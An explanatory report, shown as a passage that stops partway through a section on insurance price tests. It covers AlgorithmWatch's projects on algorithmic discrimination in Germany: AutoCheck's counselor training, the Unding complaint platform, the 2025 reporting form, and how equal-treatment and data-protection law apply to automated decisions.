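# AlgorithmWatch's work on algorithmic discrimination: AutoCheck, Unding and the campaign to reform Germany's equal treatment law

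## Why discrimination by automated decisions goes unnoticed, and what German law covers

AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit with teams in Berlin and Zurich, studies software that makes decisions about people and campaigns for rules on its use. Much of its work in Germany concerns discrimination. AlgorithmWatch's *Projects* dates Unding, a website where individuals could dispute automated decisions, to 25 February 2021, and AutoCheck, a project to train anti-discrimination counselors, to 9 March 2021. In May 2025 the organization opened a separate form for reporting suspected discrimination. It also campaigns to extend the General Equal Treatment Act (Allgemeines Gleichbehandlungsgesetz, AGG), the 2006 German statute that bans discrimination at work and in parts of private commerce. A policy brief on how to adapt the act appeared in 2022.

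All of this work responds to the same problem. People whom software treats worse because of their age or origin usually cannot tell, yet under German law it is mostly up to them to bring a claim.

### What an ADM system is

An automated decision-making (ADM) system is software that makes decisions about people, or prepares or recommends decisions for a human to make. AutoCheck's guidebook, *Automated Decision-Making Systems and Discrimination* (Wulf, 2022), gives the example of a landlord with many applicants for one apartment. A program selects the applicants who meet certain criteria, and the landlord then decides whom to invite, but only from that selection.

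Automated decisions vary in how much a person still decides. *Automatisch benachteiligt*, a legal opinion by the law professors Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh (2023), distinguishes decisions in which a person draws on information from the system, decisions in which the system leaves the person little room, and decisions in which no person takes part. (Germany's Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency, which advises people affected by discrimination, commissioned the opinion and also funded AutoCheck.) In practice, the first kind can become the second. Wulf notes that people tend to rely on a program's recommendation, and more so when they are short of time or fear the consequences of overruling it.

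The software comes in two types. In a rule-based algorithm, a programmer writes out every instruction. If an online form can't be submitted until the user ticks "male" or "female", a programmer wrote that condition. A learning algorithm derives its rules from past data by finding patterns that went with the desired result in earlier cases, then applies them to new ones. It therefore tends to repeat whatever was wrong with the earlier cases. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh mention an algorithm for admitting medical students that reused the criteria of past selections and chose a disproportionate number of white men.

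AlgorithmWatch prefers the term "ADM system" to "artificial intelligence" because, according to Wulf, "AI" suggests something close to human intelligence, and therefore something that could bear responsibility for a decision, which only humans can do. "ADM system" also covers simple tools like the form with two gender boxes, which few people would call intelligent but which can exclude someone as effectively as a learning system can.

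Neither type needs a record of a person's age or origin to sort by it. Either can use a proxy variable, which is a recorded fact that stands in for another. Wulf gives the example of "30 years of work experience", which indicates roughly how old someone is because anyone with that much experience must be at least in their mid-40s. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh add the postal code, which can stand in for origin where many migrants live in one district, and unbroken employment, which can stand in for gender because women more often interrupt their careers for pregnancy and parental leave. Deleting the sensitive column from a data set is therefore a weak safeguard. The more facts a system has about each person, the more likely some combination of them reproduces the missing one.

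### Why the people affected rarely know

People can notice unequal treatment only if they know how others were treated. A customer sees the premium an insurer quotes her but not the one it quotes her neighbor. According to AlgorithmWatch's page *Report algorithmic discrimination!*, which carries the 2025 form, unequal treatment often becomes apparent only when two people compare their experiences with the same system.

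Sometimes people do not even receive a refusal that they could compare with others'. In 2020 AlgorithmWatch placed two fictitious job ads on Facebook, one for a truck driver and one for an educator, and deliberately chose no target group. Facebook showed the truck driver ad to 4,864 men and 386 women, and the educator ad to 6,456 women and 258 men. Wulf, who recounts the experiment, suspects that the platform was maximizing clicks but had no information from Facebook to confirm it. A woman looking for work as a driver who was not shown the ad would have received no rejection and had no reason to complain.

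Even people who receive a refusal may not suspect that software was involved. Wulf wrote in 2022 that nobody in Germany had to disclose that an ADM system had supported a decision, or explain the data and assumptions behind it. Fully automated decisions were a partial exception because data protection law may require explicit consent to them, but the consent wording is usually somewhere in the contract documents or the general terms and conditions.

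Even if she learns that a program was involved, she cannot see its criteria, and often the company using it cannot either. Many companies buy their systems and data without knowing how the data were collected or whom they represent, according to Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, and a system that keeps learning may later apply different criteria. The disadvantaged group may also be one that no human would think of, so its members have probably never thought of themselves as belonging to it. AlgorithmWatch's invented example is "female dog owners above the age of 40" in a particular postal code area.

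Nobody can say how many cases go unnoticed in this way. In 2022, Wulf knew of only a few cases from Germany, which could be because such discrimination is hard to see or because it is rare.

An ADM system applies the same basic pattern to everyone, so one bad rule disadvantages every applicant who fits it, in every branch that runs the program. A prejudiced clerk harms only the people he or she deals with, and a colleague may decide differently. Flawed data can spread even further, because companies share data sets and merge them with others. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh consider this spread practically impossible to control. But because a program applies its rules consistently, a test can usually reproduce the fault, which helps the people affected.

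### What the General Equal Treatment Act covers

The Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency's *General Equal Treatment Act* explains that the AGG has been in force since 18 August 2006 and puts four EU directives into German law. The AGG has no special rules for algorithms, but Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh regard its wording as technology-neutral, so its bans apply whether a clerk or a program makes the decision. In their view, the company that deploys or uses an ADM system is responsible under the law, but the firm that developed it generally is not.

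A government bill to reform the act was still before parliament on 5 October 2026, when the legal affairs committee held a hearing on it (von Stosch, 2026, *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*). Gesetze im Internet provides an official English translation of the act as it stood before any such reform, *General Act on Equal Treatment* (2006), which includes amendments up to December 2022.

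Section 1 lists six protected characteristics: race or ethnic origin, gender, religion or belief, disability, age, and sexual orientation. The list is exhaustive and omits nationality, illness and social background, so a program that marks people down for being poor does not breach the act unless poverty is a proxy for one of the six.

Section 2(1) lists the areas of life the law covers. Most concern work: access to jobs, including selection criteria, working conditions, pay, training, and membership of unions or professional bodies. The list also includes social protection, education, and goods and services available to the public, including housing.

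Section 3 defines the two main forms of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating a person less favorably than another in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination means using a neutral-looking rule that puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. ADM systems make the two harder to tell apart. If a program weighs postal codes, for example, it may be unclear whether somebody chose that factor to keep migrants out or whether it merely has that effect. Some legal scholars have proposed a single new category for algorithmic cases. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh reject the idea because a claimant would have to understand the technology before she could say which kind of discrimination she had suffered.

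Outside work, the law protects people in private contracts less than the list of areas suggests. Section 19(1) mainly covers mass transactions, meaning contracts that a business typically concludes in large numbers on comparable terms, where who the customer is matters little or not at all. Online shopping usually fits. Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh argue that Section 19(1) also covers a system that judges creditworthiness by group membership and offers worse terms as a result. Terms might no longer seem comparable when a program calculates an individual price or credit limit for each customer, but they reply that such personalization involves no real negotiation with the customer and only improves the company's own position.

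Section 19(1) protects religion but omits belief. A landlord who lets no more than 50 apartments is generally not engaged in mass transactions, and so may usually filter applicants by age. The ban on filtering by ethnic origin still applies, because § 19(2) extends that ban alone to other contracts for publicly available goods and services. Even within mass transactions, § 20(1) allows a business to treat people differently on any ground except race or ethnic origin if it has an objective reason.

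A separate rule, § 20(2), allows private insurers to differentiate by religion, disability, age or sexual orientation only on recognized principles of risk calculation, in particular an actuarial assessment based on statistical surveys. So higher premiums for older drivers can be lawful if the statistics support them. The list omits gender, and Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, citing a 2011 judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, conclude that nothing can justify insurance rates that differ by gender.

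The General Equal Treatment Act (AGG) does not cover most of what public authorities do. It applies to the state as an employer and, in some cases, as a party to private-law contracts, but normally not to tax assessments, police patrol plans or the allocation of daycare places. Article 3 of the Basic Law, the German constitution, requires authorities to treat people equally, but it does not provide the AGG's claims to compensation or its rule on proof.

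People covered by the act have two months to make a claim. A claim against an employer must arrive in writing within that time (§ 15(4)), and under the wording of the act, the period for a rejected applicant begins on the day the rejection arrives. The same limit applies to other private contracts (§ 21(5)), with an exception for people who missed it through no fault of their own.

Section 22 of the AGG eases the burden of proof. A claimant needs to establish only facts that suggest discrimination on a protected ground, and the other side must then prove that it broke no rule. But according to Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh, this applies only to the reason for the unequal treatment, and the claimant must still fully prove that she was treated differently. With an ADM system, she typically has only the result, and the AGG gives her no right to see how the program works. The Federal Anti-Discrimination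 Agency can ask a private company for a statement, but the company does not have to answer.

Section 23 lets anti-discrimination organizations with at least 75 members, or umbrella groups of at least seven organizations, advise claimants and assist them in court, but not sue in their own name. This limit matters in cases like Facebook's distribution of the two job ads, where women lost out as a group but no individual woman could easily show that she had.

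### A filter that rejects long work histories

Suppose a logistics company pre-sorts applications with software that rejects everyone with more than 30 years of work experience. A 52-year-old dispatcher applies on a Sunday evening and receives a rejection four minutes later.

The AGG plainly applies, because § 6(1) counts applicants as employees, § 2(1) covers selection criteria, and age is a protected ground. It is less clear whether the discrimination is direct or indirect. Everyone the filter rejects is at least in their mid-40s, which suggests direct discrimination. But a 52-year-old who studied for a long time, or raised children for some years, would pass. German and European courts treat a proxy as direct discrimination when it is inseparable from the protected characteristic, as pregnancy is from gender. A long work history is probably not quite that closely tied to age, so indirect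 discrimination looks like the safer argument.

The company could try to justify the filter under Section 10, which permits different treatment by age for a legitimate aim. One of the section's examples is a maximum hiring age that ensures a reasonable period of work before retirement, but that example poorly fits a rule excluding people who may have two decades of work ahead of them. If a learning algorithm found the cutoff in old personnel data, Spiecker gen. Döhmann and Towfigh argue that the company could not rely on the correlation alone and would have to show a causal connection between the criterion and the reason it gives.

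The dispatcher has a good case on the merits, provided she can find out that she was discriminated against. The four minutes are evidence that a program decided, but not that it decided by age. A younger colleague with similar qualifications and a shorter history who got an interview would be much better evidence, and to be safe she needs to find that colleague and write to the company within two months. If she wins, § 15(6) gives her no right to the job. She can claim damages, but compensation for non-financial harm is capped at three months' salary if she would not have been hired even in a fair selection. The judgment would bind only her and the company. Other applicants rejected by the filter would each have to discover the discrimination and sue separately, unless the company voluntarily changed the software.

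## AutoCheck: how a counselor recognizes and handles a suspected case

A rejected applicant like the dispatcher might take her suspicion to an anti-discrimination office. AlgorithmWatch set up AutoCheck so that the counselor there would consider software as a possible cause and know what to ask. The project ran from February 2021 to July 2022 with funding from the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency. Jessica Wulf managed it and wrote its guidebook, which focuses on goods and private services, such as online shopping and insurance, and only touches on other areas, including work.

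### What counselors knew

Wulf started researching cases and interviewing people in February 2021, according to *How to combat algorithmic discrimination?*, AlgorithmWatch's announcement of the guidebook. She asked 15 counselors and other anti-discrimination experts what they knew about ADM systems, whether the systems had come up in their work and how important they thought the subject was.

The guidebook quotes from these interviews but gives no tallies, so it is unclear how many of the 15 had ever handled such a case. Most of the people quoted expected the problem to be important but did not know how to spot it. One counselor thought the risks very relevant but added that they "do not reach us in consulting or I do not recognize them". Another wanted to learn how to detect hidden digital processes and to have a pool of experts to ask.

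Cases were hard to find. The insurer ERGO's *Why an AI needs rules* (2021) reported that in June 2021 the team was still relying partly on tips from the public. One tip concerned an iPhone 8 that had filed some pictures of Black people under "animal". The guidebook has five main case studies, one of them from Italy. Only one, a credit refusal in the state of Hesse, came from a counseling office. The others came from journalism and AlgorithmWatch's own experiment.

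The training is a one-day, in-person workshop for 10 to 12 counselors. AlgorithmWatch's *Automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme und Diskriminierung* (2022), the workshop script, sets out four modules: basic terms, causes, recognizing a system and handling a case. In one exercise, participants work in groups of three, with one playing the client, one counseling and one observing. The client holds back important details, such as that she was shopping online, until the counselor asks.

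AlgorithmWatch also trained "multipliers", who could then run the workshop for others. Its page *AutoCheck workshops on Automated Decision-Making Systems and Discrimination* offers the script and slides to these multipliers and to experienced trainers who know the subject.

Neither the script nor the project's web pages give attendance figures, and there are only small signs of uptake. Schwulenberatung Berlin, a counseling center for queer people, has the German edition of the guidebook, Wulf's *Automatisierte Entscheidungssysteme und Diskriminierung* (2022), on its website. Wulf also presented the guidebook and the training package to national equality bodies at a session organized by Equinet, their European network. This is evidence that the material reached relevant organizations, but not that it helped any counselor recognize a case.

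### Four places where bias enters

Wulf traces unfair results to choices that people make about a system's data, its objective, its model and its application.

A system trained on data that represent a group poorly tends to work poorly for that group. In 2020 Audrey K., a Black woman, needed a biometric photo for an international driver's license and tried the photo booth at Hamburg's State Office of Transportation. The booth takes a picture only when its software recognizes a face in the right position, and it did not recognize hers. She recalled an employee saying there might be a problem with her skin color. Wulf suggests that the software may have learned mainly from light-skinned faces.

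The federal printing office, which owned the booth, blamed poor lighting and said that the technology was the latest available. In response, Wulf cites a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who found that commercial programs made more errors with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. But those programs classified faces by gender, which is a different task from detecting a face, so the study can't show what went wrong in Hamburg. The cause hardly matters for Audrey K., because lighting that works only for light skin excludes the same people as software that fails on dark skin.

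A system can also meet its objective and still treat groups unequally. In AlgorithmWatch's Facebook experiment, 92.6% of the people who saw the truck driver ad were men, and 96.2% of those who saw the educator ad were women. A surplus of men or women among Facebook's users could not explain both results. Wulf suspects that the objective was to maximize clicks. If so, and if women had clicked on educator ads more often in the past, the system would have shown them more of those ads. An objective such as gender equity would probably have led to a different distribution.

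The experiment used one ad for each job, so it can't show how typical these shares are. AlgorithmWatch called the result discriminatory in its 2022 policy brief on the AGG, *Algorithmenbasierte Diskriminierung*, but noted that it did not mean the word in the legal sense, because the law here is unclear.

The Hesse case concerns the model, the simplified picture of reality that a system uses for its calculations. In credit scoring, someone has to decide which recorded traits count, and the agency then places a person in a group with similar traits and assumes she will pay as that group did in the past.

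In 2021 a woman of around 40 tried to buy clothes online and pay by invoice after the purchase. An automated credit check turned her down, although she had a good job and, to her knowledge, no negative entries with credit agencies. When she phoned the credit agency, an employee told her that women her age "were divorced and therefore destitute". If that was why she was rejected, the credit check used age and gender to predict whether someone would pay.

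He may have been wrong. Wulf describes his remark as an assumption, and it reached her third-hand, from the employee to the customer to her counselor. In AlgorithmWatch's policy brief, he only supposes that the system probably combined age and gender, but in the workshop's role play he states the divorce theory as a fact. Wulf acknowledges that she does not know the actual reason for the refusal, and says the same about the photo booth and the Facebook ads.

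The last of the four choices is how people apply a finished system. Wulf has no German case for this and relies on research into automation bias, the tendency to trust a program's recommendation too much. She suggests asking whether staff received training, whether they may overrule the system, and whether they realistically can when time and personnel are short. Even a system without technical bias can do harm through how it is used. Face recognition that worked equally well on everyone would still be racist in its application if its operators used it mainly against Black people.

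A counselor will rarely find out which of these choices caused a particular result. But the list helps her see why a company's assurance about one of them, such as that a photo booth's software is up to date, does not rule out the others as causes.

### Recognizing an ADM system

Wulf's guidebook lists questions that counselors can use without technical knowledge. The questions are about the client's dealings with the company, and the Hesse case shows how much a counselor can learn from the answers.

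A counselor first asks where the interaction took place. The woman in Hesse was shopping online, which makes an ADM system more likely, but this is weak evidence because so many transactions now take place online. An offline setting doesn't rule out such a system either, since a bank employee may run a credit check while the customer sits at the desk.

The counselor next checks whether a form asked the client for a protected characteristic or a possible proxy variable, and whether she uploaded documents that revealed one. Wulf does not report what the woman in Hesse entered, but a customer account often already contains a date of birth and gender. A suspicious field may be harmless, since a credit agency can need a date of birth to tell apart two people with the same name. A form without a gender field may still collect a first name, which can indicate gender.

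The speed and wording of the reply are the easiest clues to misread. An immediate decision, or a quick one after the client has uploaded many documents, suggests that no person examined the case. The woman in Hesse, for example, learned of her refusal during the purchase. Such speed is good evidence of automation but not of discrimination, because a program can refuse someone just as quickly over an unpaid bill. Wulf also lists, as signs of automation, words such as "automated" and "computerized" and the standard sentence that a letter was generated automatically and is valid without a signature. That sentence may mean only that a computer printed the letter after a clerk made the decision.

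A credit check is very likely when a customer wants to pay on account or in installments, and likely for continuing contracts such as rent or a phone plan. The woman had chosen to pay on account, which strongly suggests that she was scored. But the cause may be a negative entry that she did not know about, so she should ask the agency for her data before anyone accuses it of discrimination.

The last question is whether the client consented to a credit check or to automated processing. Wulf quotes an online bookstore's privacy policy, under which a service provider calculates the risk of non-payment with "mathematical-statistical methods". Such a clause shows what the company may do with customers' data, but not that it did so in a particular case.

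In the Hesse case, the setting, the speed of the refusal and the payment method all point to an automated credit check. The only evidence that age or gender played a role came from the woman's phone call, and Wulf's list has no question about what employees said. A counselor should add one, and ask the client to write down the employee's name, the date and the exact words while she remembers them.

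### Choosing a response

Wulf advises a counselor who suspects an ADM system to contact AlgorithmWatch, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency or the Anti-Discrimination Association Germany, because few offices have experience with such cases. As in any other case, the counselor also has to find out what the client wants. An apology satisfies many people, according to AlgorithmWatch's policy brief. But when the cause is a program, an apology doesn't change the rule it applies, so the next customer will get the same result.

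Documentation takes little effort and makes sense in every case. A note in the case file, or a separate category in the office's database, lets counselors find similar complaints later and compare them with those of other offices. A single refusal could have many causes, but chance would be a much less likely explanation if companies using the same credit agency had refused ten women around 40. Even then, the office would need to know how men of that age fared.

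The next easiest step is to ask the company for a statement. Wulf supplies a template in which the counselor asks whether the company used an ADM system, which software it was, whether a human made or checked the decision, and how the company guarded against discrimination. The last question is how the company ensured that it used no personal characteristics. This question is weak because a credit agency can't score anyone without personal data, and a company whose program relies on proxies could truthfully reply that it never records gender. A better question would be which data went into the decision and which of them counted against the client.

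Paired testing can provide evidence without the company's cooperation. Two applicants who differ, as far as possible, only in the suspected characteristic make the same request, and the tester compares the results. ADM systems suit this method because they are consistent. Online forms are the easiest to test. If a woman gets no answer from a housing portal, she or her counselor can send the same inquiry under a man's name.

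An Italian study used the method on a larger scale. Udo Enwerenezor, who has Italian and Nigerian citizenship, had noticed when phoning insurers that car insurance cost more if he gave his nationality as Nigerian. He could no longer make this comparison once insurers moved online and asked for his tax code. Researchers from the universities of Padua and Udine and from Carnegie Mellon University then requested quotes for fictitious drivers through comparison portals. A driver born in Ghana could pay over €1,000 more than an otherwise identical driver from Milan.

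Credit checks are much harder to test. An invented person has no payment history, so the testers need real people with similar records. The testers also see only whether the shop accepts or refuses each person, which hides most of what the program does.

In an invented example, a shop lets customers with at least 600 points buy on account, and its scoring program deducts 15 points from women around 40. The shop accepts both a man with 680 points and an otherwise identical woman with 665. It refuses both if they have 560 and 545. He passes and she fails only if he has between 600 and 614 points. If men's scores are spread evenly from 500 to 699, that happens in 15 of 200 cases, or 7.5%. Testers who tried a single random pair would therefore miss the deduction more than nine times out of ten, and they would need 39 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

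The Italian researchers did not have this problem because they compared prices, which reveal a surcharge of any size. In a credit case, testers could get similar detail by comparing the scores themselves, if the participants can obtain them. A single pair can also wrongly suggest discrimination, because two real people are never identical and the woman may have failed for another reason.

The results may be more useful in negotiations than in court. Outside housing, Wulf found little case law on whether judges accept such tests as circumstantial evidence. She refers counselors to three organizations that have carried out tests, in Dortmund, Saxony and Berlin.

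Publicity can help even without a lawsuit. So few German cases are known that other possible victims and politicians learn something new from each one. Publicity also has risks that the guidebook does not discuss. The client may not want attention, and an office that publicly calls a program sexist based on an employee's guess could have to retract the accusation.

A lawsuit costs the most and requires the most evidence. Wulf sees a case for strategic litigation, which aims to change a practice beyond the individual dispute, because an automated rule affects many people in the same way. The client's claim has to reach the company within the AGG's two-month limit whether or not she sues, and that limit will often expire before a large test is finished.

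In the Hesse case, the counselor thought testing was suitable in principle, since scoring always follows the same logic. But a meaningful test would have required a very large number of similar people, and neither the woman nor the office could afford it. They also did not sue, because the chance of winning under the AGG seemed too low to justify the cost. The woman's complaint did lead the online retailer to change its credit agency. This may have helped the shop's other customers, but Wulf does not report whether anyone checked if the new agency scored women differently. The old agency could go on using the same model for its other clients.

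### Rights to an explanation since 2022

The guidebook's legal advice is wrong on one point and out of date on several others. Wulf wrote that fully automated decisions require the explicit consent of the person affected, citing Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law. But Article 22 also permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract with the person, or when EU or national law authorizes them with suitable safeguards. A counselor who finds no consent clause therefore can't rule out a fully automated decision or conclude that the company broke the law.

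The GDPR is more useful for getting information. Under Article 15, people can request a copy of their data and, where Article 22 applies, meaningful information about the logic of the decision. But in 2021 a credit agency could reply that it only calculated a score and the retailer made the decision, while the retailer could reply that it did not know how the agency had calculated it.

The EU's Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023, in a case about Schufa, Germany's largest credit agency (C-634/21). The court held that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into a contract. A shop that automatically refuses everyone below a certain score seems to fit that description.

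In February 2025 the court ruled on what an explanation must contain (C-203/22). An Austrian phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit assessment. The court held that she could demand an intelligible account of how the assessment had actually used her data to reach its result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. A company can, for example, tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. If it claims that the information is a trade secret, it must submit the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

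This could have replaced much of the test that the woman in Hesse couldn't afford. Today her counselor could ask the credit agency whether, with the same record, a man her age or a 55-year-old woman would have received a better score. The agency wouldn't have to answer in exactly that form, but it would have to explain which data it used and how.

Article 22 covers only decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, and an agency might argue that a decision has neither if the shopper can still pay another way. The GDPR also gives companies a month to reply, and two more for complex requests, so a counselor should send the AGG claim without waiting for the explanation.

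Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which was still a draft when Wulf wrote, adds a right to an explanation of decisions that relied on a high-risk AI system. If such a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and people believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the company that used the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22, Article 86 also covers decisions a human made on the basis of the system's output. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes, and so do those that filter job applications. Software that only follows rules written by humans, such as a form with two gender boxes, generally falls outside the act.

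It is less clear whether anyone can use the right yet. The EU amended the act in summer 2026 but kept its general start date of 2 August 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus AI* by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte. The amendment postponed sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III to 2 December 2027 for this group of high-risk systems, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Article 86 is in a different chapter, so on that reading it already applies. But the provision that classifies systems as high-risk is in the postponed part, so a company could argue that it has no high-risk systems to explain until December 2027. A counselor can cite Article 86 in a letter now, but the GDPR is the safer basis for the request.

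## Unding and the 2025 form: how individuals report an automated decision

AlgorithmWatch has given people who suspect that software treated them unfairly two ways to report it without going to a counselor. Its website Unding, launched in February 2021, passed complaints on to the company or authority responsible. The form AlgorithmWatch opened in May 2025 collects reports for its own research and advocacy.

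### How Unding handled a complaint

Unding, German for an outrageous absurdity, was a platform for people who wanted to dispute an automated decision but could not find anyone to complain to. AlgorithmWatch's project description, *Unding.de*, calls it a messenger service. A user described what had happened, and Unding forwarded the complaint to the company or authority responsible. It then sent follow-ups, told the user of any news and helped them answer official replies.

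Anna Lena Schiller managed the project. In her re:publica conference profile, *Anna Lena Schiller*, she describes Unding as a platform for reporting "algorithms gone rogue". At launch, Unding was still being tested and was available only in German.

Unding also covered problems other than discrimination. Besides photo booths and refused loans, AlgorithmWatch gave the example of navigation apps that send so much traffic through a neighborhood that residents can't safely cross the street. Those residents may never have used the app. They have no contract with its provider, and the app has made no decision about them personally. Neither the AGG nor the GDPR's right to an explanation is therefore likely to help them, which leaves complaining as one of the few things they can do.

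AlgorithmWatch announced the platform alongside a test of navigation apps, which it describes in *In Berlin, Google Maps and TomTom encourage car drivers to disregard the law*. In January 2021 it checked routes through Berlin's cycle streets, which are closed to cars except those of residents. Google Maps and TomTom both sent drivers down Bergmannstraße, part of which had been a cycle street since 2008. Only TomTom sent them down Prinzregentenstraße, a cycle street since 2010.

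A platform that forwards complaints to the responsible party first has to work out who that is, which was hard in this case because each candidate could blame another. Both companies blamed errors in their databases, and a Google representative added that users were responsible for their own conduct. A spokeswoman for the city said that routing services were not subject to any state control. The city's own records were also poor. Its official map of cycle streets dated from 2011, and a newer map by a city-owned company lacked at least one street.

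By 11 March, Google had corrected the streets AlgorithmWatch named, but it was still sending drivers down other cycle streets in Germany. TomTom said it had fixed several streets in its database and that the new version could take up to six months to roll out. AlgorithmWatch got these answers by contacting the companies itself, and a resident writing through Unding might have received a different response.

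### Clemens Li and the three-character minimum

The best-documented complaint connected with Unding came from Clemens Li, a retired IT consultant in Oldenburg, whose story appears in AlgorithmWatch's *Fixing Online Forms Shouldn’t Wait Until Retirement*. In June 2013, when a bitcoin cost about €50, Li tried to register with the cryptocurrency exchange Bitcoin.de, but the online form rejected his surname. He tried to complain but could not reach anyone. On 20 December, the support team emailed him that the system required three characters and asked him to register as "Li." with a full stop, which he refused to do.

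In June 2020 the sign-up form of EWE Go, a scooter-sharing service in Oldenburg, also rejected Li's name. He complained by email, and in late July the company promised to fix the mistake as soon as possible. Two weeks later it wrote that it had not found a definitive solution and asked him to put his first and last names together in the surname field. Li refused again and accused the developers of racism. In October a senior manager objected to the accusation but told him the form now accepted his name.

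Both companies asked Li to enter his name incorrectly. If he had agreed, he would have got his account, but the next person called Li would have run into the same error. EWE Go changed the rule only after he refused and wrote again. A platform that sends reminders and helps with replies could make such persistence easier for people with less time or confidence than Li.

Li emailed these complaints himself rather than using Unding, which launched four months after EWE Go fixed its form. AlgorithmWatch published his story to find participants for an Unding survey on online forms.

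The rule Li encountered may also have been illegal. A three-character minimum excludes people with some of the most common surnames in China, so it could be indirect discrimination by ethnic origin. The minimum would be hard to call necessary after EWE Go had managed without it. Li took his surname from his wife, whom he married in Shanghai, so a company might object that the rule had nothing to do with his own origin. The EU's Court of Justice rejected a similar objection in 2015 (C-83/14), in the case of a Bulgarian shopkeeper who was not Roma but complained about how an electricity company treated a mainly Roma district.

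If Li had wanted compensation from Bitcoin.de, he would have lost the claim by waiting for its reply, because the AGG's two-month limit passed in August 2013. A complaint meets that limit only if it asserts a claim, such as one for damages or for removal of the rule. Someone who only tells a company that its form is broken has probably not asserted a claim, whether she writes to the company herself or uses a platform.

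AlgorithmWatch has three English-language items on Unding: the project description, the navigation test and Li's story. None of them includes the number of complaints, a response rate, an evaluation or any information on whether the site still runs.

### The form that opened in May 2025

The newer form went online on 19 May 2025, at the start of a summer campaign on algorithmic discrimination in work, migration and gender issues. AlgorithmWatch wants to investigate the reports and confront providers and politicians with the evidence, according to its press release *Algorithmic discrimination* (2025). The release's examples of possible evidence come from abroad. In France, a welfare system covering 13 million households marked people with disabilities, single mothers and people with low incomes as fraud risks. At the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, exam software using face recognition disproportionately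 flagged students with darker skin.

People who use the form briefly describe what happened and why they consider it unjust. They can add screenshots, photos of letters, or a short audio or video recording. AlgorithmWatch particularly wants them to think about what information they entered, for example in an order form.

People can report anonymously or under a pseudonym, and they decide how AlgorithmWatch may use what they send. Anonymity makes it easier to report an employer or a landlord, but it can limit what investigators learn. For example, they can't follow up with someone who left no contact details and forgot to mention that she had asked to pay in installments.

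AlgorithmWatch then tries to find out whether an automated system caused the result and whether the same thing is happening on a large scale. It can explain to the person who filed the report what may have happened in her case, but it does not give legal advice and recommends that she also contact an equality body or counseling office. She should do so quickly, because reporting to AlgorithmWatch does not stop the two-month limit from running.

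The Berlin team handles reports from the EU, and the Zurich team handles those from Switzerland, where AlgorithmWatch CH issued its own call for cases on 6 June 2025. The Swiss home page has entries up to September 2026 but lists no findings from the reports. No results from the German form seem to have appeared either.

Unding was for people who wanted an answer from a particular company. It could help someone even if nobody else had the same problem, but the company had to learn of the complaint and could settle it by fixing that person's account alone. The 2025 form lets AlgorithmWatch compare reports about many companies and look for a common cause without having to reveal who sent them, though the people who report may get nothing out of it themselves. The difference is partly one of emphasis, because AlgorithmWatch also hoped that Unding's users would together send a message to companies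 and politicians.

### What self-reports can show

A single report can be enough to confirm a fault if outsiders can check the rule. Anyone could confirm Li's complaint by typing a two-letter surname into the same form. A program applies its rule the same way to everyone, so a fault confirmed in one case almost certainly affects others.

Most rules are not so visible, so a report is only a lead. Several independent reports about the same company and the same kind of customer are a stronger lead, but reports may also cluster because a newspaper has just written about that company or a campaign has asked about one subject. After a summer of publicity about work, migration and gender, AlgorithmWatch should expect more reports on those subjects whether or not discrimination is more common there.

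For the same reason, nobody can calculate from such reports how common discrimination is. The number of justified reports depends on how many people a system harms, what share of them notice and what share of those report it. Suppose a hidden surcharge affects 10,000 customers, of whom 1% notice, while a faulty form turns away 200 people, all of whom notice. If a tenth of those who notice send a report, AlgorithmWatch receives 10 reports about the surcharge and 20 about the form, even though the surcharge harms 50 times as many people.

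Some systems may produce no reports at all. AlgorithmWatch mentions police software that draws up patrol plans from crime statistics. People in a heavily patrolled neighborhood see more officers but cannot tell that the patrols were planned with software.

### When a higher insurance quote counts as evidence

AlgorithmWatch offers a sample message to show people what to write. In it, a fictional sender explains that an insurance company quoted her more than someone she knows pays, and that she suspects an automated system linked her personal data to a higher risk of claims.

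As it stands, the message is weak evidence. Insurers normally estimate the risk of claims, and the sender names no protected characteristic. She also compares a new quote with what an existing customer pays, perhaps under a years-old contract. She would first need two quotes from the same insurer on the same day, for the same coverage, deductible and payment schedule.

Then she would have to account for everything else that affects the price, which is a lot if this is car insurance. For *Diskriminierung bei Waren und Dienstleistungen im digitalen Raum* (2026), Pape, Dieckmann and colleagues tested prices for compulsory car liability insurance on a German comparison portal, where each request required 44 entries. Preliminary tests and conversations with people in the industry pointed to five main influences: age, place of residence, car model, annual mileage and no-claims class, which rises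 with the years a person has driven without an accident.

The researchers used partly automated software to request 640 sets of quotes for invented drivers over about a month. Every driver lived in the same town in Thuringia, owned a 2014 Ford Fiesta and drove 6,000 km a year. The researchers varied age, gender and no-claims class, and for each request they averaged the 20 cheapest offers. Middle-aged and older drivers received these average annual prices:

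| No-claims class | Ages 45–55 | Ages 65–75 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €470 | €730 | €260 (55%) |
| 8 | €320 | €508 | €188 (59%) |
| 21 | €226 | €343 | €117 (51%) |

As Pape and colleagues point out, the gap narrows in euros as the no-claims class rises, but it hardly changes as a percentage. Older drivers paid at least 50% more in every class. Men and women received almost identical average quotes (€421.97 and €422.02).

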